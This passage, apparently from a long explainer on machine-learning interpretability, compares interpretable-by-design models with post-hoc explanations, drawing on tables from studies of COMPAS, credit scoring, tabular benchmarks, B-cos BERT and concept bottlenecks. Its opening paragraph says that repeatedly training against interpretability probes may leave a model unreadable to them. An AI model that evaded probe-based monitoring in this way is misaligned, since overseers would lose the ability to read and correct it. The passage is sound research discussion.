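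The remaining reply, which has the most direct evidence, is to measure whether the signal survives. In both Goodfire's experiment and the one with updated probes, the property was still readable after training. However, the models had between 7 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the most capable ones, and Nanda expects that repeatedly updating a probe will make a model unreadable if training continues for long enough. Both checks also used probes, and Anthropic's text-translating tools might not correctly describe a model that probes can still read.

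## Which approach does better when both are tested on the same task?

Most studies of heatmaps used different models and data from most studies of concept bottlenecks, so their results can't be compared directly. A fair comparison needs the same data for both approaches. It also needs accuracy figures alongside the explanation scores, because a poor model can be easy to explain. For example, in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) started with one linear model for a whole table of data and added a correction that differs from row to row. On ten datasets, the correction raised accuracy from 76.1% to 89.9% but lowered two of their explanation scores, so anyone choosing by those two scores would have picked the far less accurate model.

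The comparison should also use an explanation score that neither approach used in training, since a network trained with a penalty on input gradients will look good when judged by its input gradients. Built-in explanations need testing as much as heatmaps do. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) repeats Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that inherent interpretability is "merely a claim that needs to be verified".

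### Rule lists and credit scores

Rudin argues that, for tables of meaningful variables, simple models such as logistic regression and decision lists usually predict about as well as neural networks or large collections of decision trees, if the data are properly prepared. The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts reoffending and that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS takes more than 130 facts about a person, while a three-rule list produced by the CORELS algorithm uses only age, sex and prior offences. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compared COMPAS with CORELS rule lists on ten test sets. The rule lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%, with a standard deviation of almost 2 points for each. Both wrongly flagged black people much more often than white people.

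A long questionnaire also gives clerks more chances to make mistakes. If they enter each answer wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error ($1 - 0.99^{130}$).

This example is weaker evidence about complex models than people often assume, because it doesn't compare a simple model with a complicated one. COMPAS is opaque because it is secret, and Rudin notes that its documentation suggests a formula people could read. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, whereas CORELS learned from records of the same kind as the test records. The comparison still gives courts little reason to pay for COMPAS.

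Interpretable and opaque models performed about equally well on a credit dataset that the scoring company FICO released for a competition to explain opaque models. The organisers believed that no accurate interpretable model existed for it. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an accuracy of 72.2% for an eight-layer neural network, 72.3% for boosted trees and 73.8% for an additive model that people can read. A decision tree with seven leaves, which took 8.1 seconds to compute, reached about 72%. The margins of error are around 2 points, so these differences don't show that any one model is more accurate than the others.

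### Many equally good models

The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses describe the same murder differently. The Rashomon set contains every model whose loss is close to that of the best model $f^*$:

$$\{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon \,\}$$

If the Rashomon set, the set of models nearly as good as the best one, is large, it probably includes a simple model. Suppose every complex model has a simple one within a distance $\delta$, measured by how differently the two behave. Then every ball of radius $\delta$ inside the set contains at least one simple model, so a set with room for four non-overlapping balls contains at least four simple models.

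Rudin and her co-authors attribute large Rashomon sets, meaning large sets of models that perform about equally well, partly to noise. Nobody can predict loan defaults or arrests perfectly, and a complex model tends to fit the noise in its training data. Analysts who notice this switch to simpler models, many of which perform about equally well. The label of a horse photograph is rarely in doubt, so noise gives less reason to expect that a simple model could replace an image classifier. In their 2021 survey, Rudin and colleagues suggest running several very different algorithms on the data as a practical test. If they all perform about the same, a simple model may well match them.

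The effect also limits what people can learn from a readable model. On the credit data, scrambling an external risk score raised the loss of the boosted trees by 18% and that of the additive model by 1%. Scrambling the share of available credit in use raised the loss of logistic regression by 23% and left the additive model's unchanged. Caraker and colleagues' warning about SHAP rankings therefore applies to readable models too, because the reasons read from a model describe that model and not the data.

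### Larger comparisons on tables

Eisenberg and colleagues compared many models on 386 benchmark-dataset pairs. TabICLv2 is an opaque foundation model for tables that takes labelled rows as context and predicts labels for new rows without further training. CatBoost combines many decision trees. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) adds up separate learned effects of the features, which people can inspect. The figures are average accuracies in percent on the four benchmarks.

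| Model | Readable? | CC-18 | TabArena-Lite | TALENT | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | No | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| CatBoost | No | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| TICL³ | Partly | 85.6 | 87.7 | 81.7 | 83.3 |
| EBM | Yes | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |

Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) come within 2 points of CatBoost on every benchmark, much as Rudin's argument predicts, but logistic regression trails CatBoost by 4 to 9 points. TabICLv2, which was released after Rudin made that argument, leads the EBMs by 1.4 to 5.1 points. The tests used at most 1,600 training rows per dataset, so the order could differ on larger tables.

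TICL³, their own design, recovers most of that gap by borrowing from the opaque model. It first fits one linear model to TabICLv2's predictions for the whole dataset. For each new row, it finds up to 400 training rows that TabICLv2 represents similarly, and fits a second linear model to the errors that the first one makes on them. The two sets of coefficients add up to a single linear rule. The contribution of feature $j$ to the score is

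$$a_j = (z_j - \bar{z}_j)\, W_j$$

where $z_j$ is the feature's value in this row, $\bar{z}_j$ its average in the training data and $W_j$ the combined coefficient. This explains the score exactly, but not why the software chose those 400 rows, which also depends on the features. A feature with a coefficient of zero may still have affected the prediction.

The choice of readable model matters even more in *XNNTab* (2025), which builds a readable neural network with a sparse autoencoder. The network's F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) was within 0.02 of the opaque XGBoost's on six of seven datasets and 0.06 behind on the seventh. Logistic regression, another readable model, came close to XGBoost on some datasets but scored 0.36 against 0.97 on another.

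No interpretable method is best on every dataset. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, usually did best at predicting numbers. Methods that search for especially small models took much longer to train. The study included no opaque models, but it cites *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) as strong evidence, though only for additive models, that interpretability doesn't have to reduce performance.

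Benchmarks may also understate what readable models offer, because they keep the data fixed. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. The larger gains came from reading the models to find and correct errors in the data.

### When the true features are known

Eisenberg and colleagues tested the explanations themselves on four tasks with artificial data, where they knew which features determined each label. These features varied from row to row. Each method could name as many features as actually determined the label, and an F1 score of 1 would mean that it always named the right ones.

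| Method | Type | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LIME on TabICLv2 | Post-hoc | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients on TabICLv2 | Post-hoc | 0.65 |
| GradientSHAP on TabICLv2 | Post-hoc | 0.60 |
| KernelSHAP on TabICLv2 | Post-hoc | 0.60 |
| TICL³ | Built-in | 0.54 |
| MAPLE (a local linear model) | Built-in | 0.49 |
| EBM | Built-in | 0.46 |

All four post-hoc methods beat TICL³ on all four tasks. Eisenberg and colleagues don't consider these methods direct competitors to TICL³, because post-hoc scores don't determine any prediction. That is a fair point about faithfulness, but this test doesn't measure faithfulness. A readable model that relies on the wrong features gets a low score even when its explanation accurately shows which features it used. The post-hoc methods may have scored higher because the opaque model learned the tasks better.

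Here, an explained opaque model gave better answers about the world, which is useful to a biologist looking for risk genes. That doesn't help a rejected loan applicant, who wants to know about the lender's model.

In another test, every method explained the same model, TICL³, so accuracy could not differ. The researchers replaced features with their averages, starting with the one that supported the prediction most, and checked how consistently the predicted probability fell. TICL³'s own coefficients came second of ten with a score of 0.470, behind a learned explainer called REAL-X (0.534) and ahead of LIME (0.449) and KernelSHAP (0.384). TICL³ took 0.027 seconds to produce a prediction with its built-in explanation, compared with about 54 seconds using KernelSHAP. Some learned explainers were just as fast per row, but needed at least 41 seconds of preparation for each dataset.

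### Text classifiers converted to a readable form

Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, compared the two approaches on text. They converted pretrained language models such as BERT into a form that provides its own attributions, then fine-tuned them for classification. An ordinary unit in a network computes $w^\top x + b$. A B-cos unit computes

$$\hat{w}^\top x \cdot |\cos(x, \hat{w})|^{B-1}$$

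where $\hat{w}$ is the weight vector scaled to length 1, and the cosine measures how closely the input $x$ points in the same direction. With $B = 1$, the second factor disappears. With $B = 1.5$, the value used in the main experiments, inputs that match the weights poorly count for less. Two inputs of equal length with cosines of 0.9 and 0.3 give outputs in the ratio 3 to 1 when $B = 1$, and 5.2 to 1 when $B = 1.5$. Training therefore pushes the weights towards patterns that matter for the task.

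Since no unit adds a constant $b$, the network reduces to a linear function $W(x)\,x$ for each text, and the score splits exactly into one contribution per token. However, $W(x)$ depends on the text, so removing a token may not change the score by that token's contribution. Wang and colleagues therefore hid the highest-ranked 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the tokens, and measured the average drop in the probability of the model's answer. A larger drop suggests a more faithful explanation.

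| Explanation and model | News topics | Film reviews | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best post-hoc method, ordinary BERT | 52.2 | 58.3 | 44.9 |
| Best post-hoc method, B-cos BERT | 58.0 | 70.1 | 44.9 |
| B-cos explanation, B-cos BERT | 64.2 | 75.3 | 59.7 |

The B-cos explanations lead the best post-hoc methods on ordinary BERT by 14.6 points on average. Part of this lead comes from the model rather than the explanations, because LIME also scored higher on B-cos BERT than on ordinary BERT. When both kinds of explanation are tested on B-cos BERT, the lead shrinks to 8.7 points.

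In a second test, which doesn't require hiding words, the researchers joined texts from different classes and checked whether the attribution for each class fell on the text from that class. B-cos explanations did best on news and hate speech, but on film reviews Shapley values for ordinary BERT scored 71.3%, compared with 70.3% for B-cos.

Converting BERT to a B-cos model lowered accuracy by about 1 point or less on news and hate speech and by 4.2 points on film reviews. It also made the model rely more on one shortcut, the word "black". In the hate-speech data, 49% of the test texts containing that word had a positive label. Ordinary BERT gave that label to 53% of them, the B-cos version to 57%, and a version with $B = 2.5$ to 74%. The clearer explanations should make this shortcut easier to notice if someone checks for it.

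Five students then rated the plausibility of explanations for 50 texts, scoring from 1 to 5 how well they understood each explanation and how far they agreed with it. They rated the B-cos explanations higher than those from three post-hoc methods on both counts, and the differences were statistically significant. Wang and colleagues tested only classifiers, so the results provide little evidence about models that write text. They also did not compare B-cos with other built-in designs.

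### Adding concepts to a finished network

If people know which concepts they want, training the network to estimate them works better than looking for them afterwards. Koh and colleagues trained probes to find the knee concepts in an ordinary network that had not been trained on them. The probes' estimates had an average correlation of 0.72 with the true values, compared with 0.84 for bottleneck networks, which are trained to estimate the concepts.

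Finished networks are much easier to obtain, however, and Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, turn them into bottlenecks without changing them. For each concept, they collect 50 pairs of pictures with and without it and find the direction $c_i$ that separates the two groups in the network's internal activity $f(x)$. The concept's value is

$$\frac{f(x) \cdot c_i}{\|c_i\|^2}$$

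and a sparse linear classifier predicts the label from these values. The pictures can come from another dataset, which avoids labelling the training data. A hybrid version adds a second classifier that uses the original activity to make up for missing concepts. The table gives accuracy for the first three tasks and AUROC for the last two, all in percent.

| Task | Original network | Concepts only | Hybrid |
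|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 88.8 | 77.7 | 87.1 |
| CIFAR-100 (finer classes) | 70.1 | 52.0 | 68.0 |
| Birds | 61.2 | 58.8 | 61.0 |
| Skin lesions, HAM10000 | 96.3 | 94.7 | 96.2 |
| Skin lesions, ISIC | 82.1 | 73.6 | 80.1 |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues say the concept-only version performs comparably to the original model on every dataset except CIFAR-100, but it also lost 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ISIC. On HAM10000, eight concepts were nearly enough to match the original model. The hybrid recovers most of the losses by letting information bypass the concepts, as the residual in Steerling-8B does. On the bird classification task, a bottleneck trained from the start needed 20 times as many concept annotations to reach similar accuracy.

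Good accuracy doesn't show that the concepts mean what their names suggest. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that random directions can be competitive too. To see why, suppose the network's activity varies in only two ways, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and two meaningless "concepts" have the values $p_1 = z_1 + 2z_2$ and $p_2 = 3z_1 - z_2$. Then

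$$z_1 = \frac{p_1 + 2p_2}{7}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{3p_1 - p_2}{7}$$

so a linear classifier can recover everything the original network knew, and ignore the names.

Schmalwasser and colleagues identify two ways concepts can go wrong even without this problem. First, pictures of a concept in the borrowed dataset may look different from those in the task. To check for this, they suggest training a simple classifier to tell the two datasets apart. If it succeeds easily, the concept values are less trustworthy. Second, when a vision-language model supplies the labels, it may make consistent mistakes, such as always labelling "sky" and "clouds" together, which don't cancel out as random mistakes tend to.

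Laguna and colleagues took a different route in 2024, fine-tuning an opaque network so that its answers respond when a person corrects a concept.

### Whether people make better decisions

In *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) argue, against Rudin, that an explanation can help a doctor without matching the model's computation. They note that doctors rely on colleagues' explanations, which often don't describe how the colleague reached the judgement. They cite a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when an opaque system came with heatmaps. The radiologists followed correct predictions more often and overruled more of the wrong ones. Hatherley and colleagues also cite a 2021 study in which people working with a model did worse when explanations were added.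 The radiology study supports heatmaps over no explanation, but it didn't compare them with a readable model.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues had people edit a concept classifier's weights directly. The edits improved its performance on new kinds of data without retraining, a practical benefit that heatmaps don't offer. But this measures how well people repair a model rather than how well they make decisions with its help.

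*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) summarises the study that comes closest to a direct comparison, which was done in real policy settings. That study found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and the interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain than the opaque ones. None of these studies gave the same people an interpretable model and an equally accurate opaque model with explanations, then counted their correct decisions with each.

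### The results side by side

There is no direct comparison for frontier language models, because no developer has published two of them, one built to be interpretable and one ordinary, trained on the same data with the same amount of computation. Guide Labs, for example, could compare Steerling-8B only with other developers' models. In the table, a positive accuracy difference means the more readable model was more accurate.

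| Task | Compared | Accuracy difference (points) | Explanation measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting rearrest | CORELS rule lists and COMPAS | +0.5 | None | Tie on accuracy |
| Predicting loan default | Additive model and boosted trees | +1.5 | None | Tie on accuracy |
| 386 evaluations on tables | TICL³ and TabICLv2 | −0.3 to −1.6 | None | Opaque model slightly ahead |
| Four artificial tables | TICL³ and post-hoc methods on TabICLv2 | Not measured on equal terms | Finding the true features | Post-hoc better, 0.60 to 0.71 against 0.54 |
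| Ten real tables | TICL³'s coefficients and nine post-hoc methods | None (same model) | Replacing features in ranked order | Built-in second of ten |
| Classifying texts | B-cos BERT and ordinary BERT | About −1 to −4.2 | Hiding the top-ranked tokens | Built-in better by 14.6 points |
| Grading knee X-rays | Trained bottleneck and probes on an ordinary network | Bottleneck slightly better | Correlation with true concepts | Built-in better, 0.84 against 0.72 |
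| Five image tasks | Concepts added afterwards and the original network | −1.6 to −18.1 | None | Depends on the concepts available |
| Frontier language models | No direct comparison | Unknown | None | Unknown |
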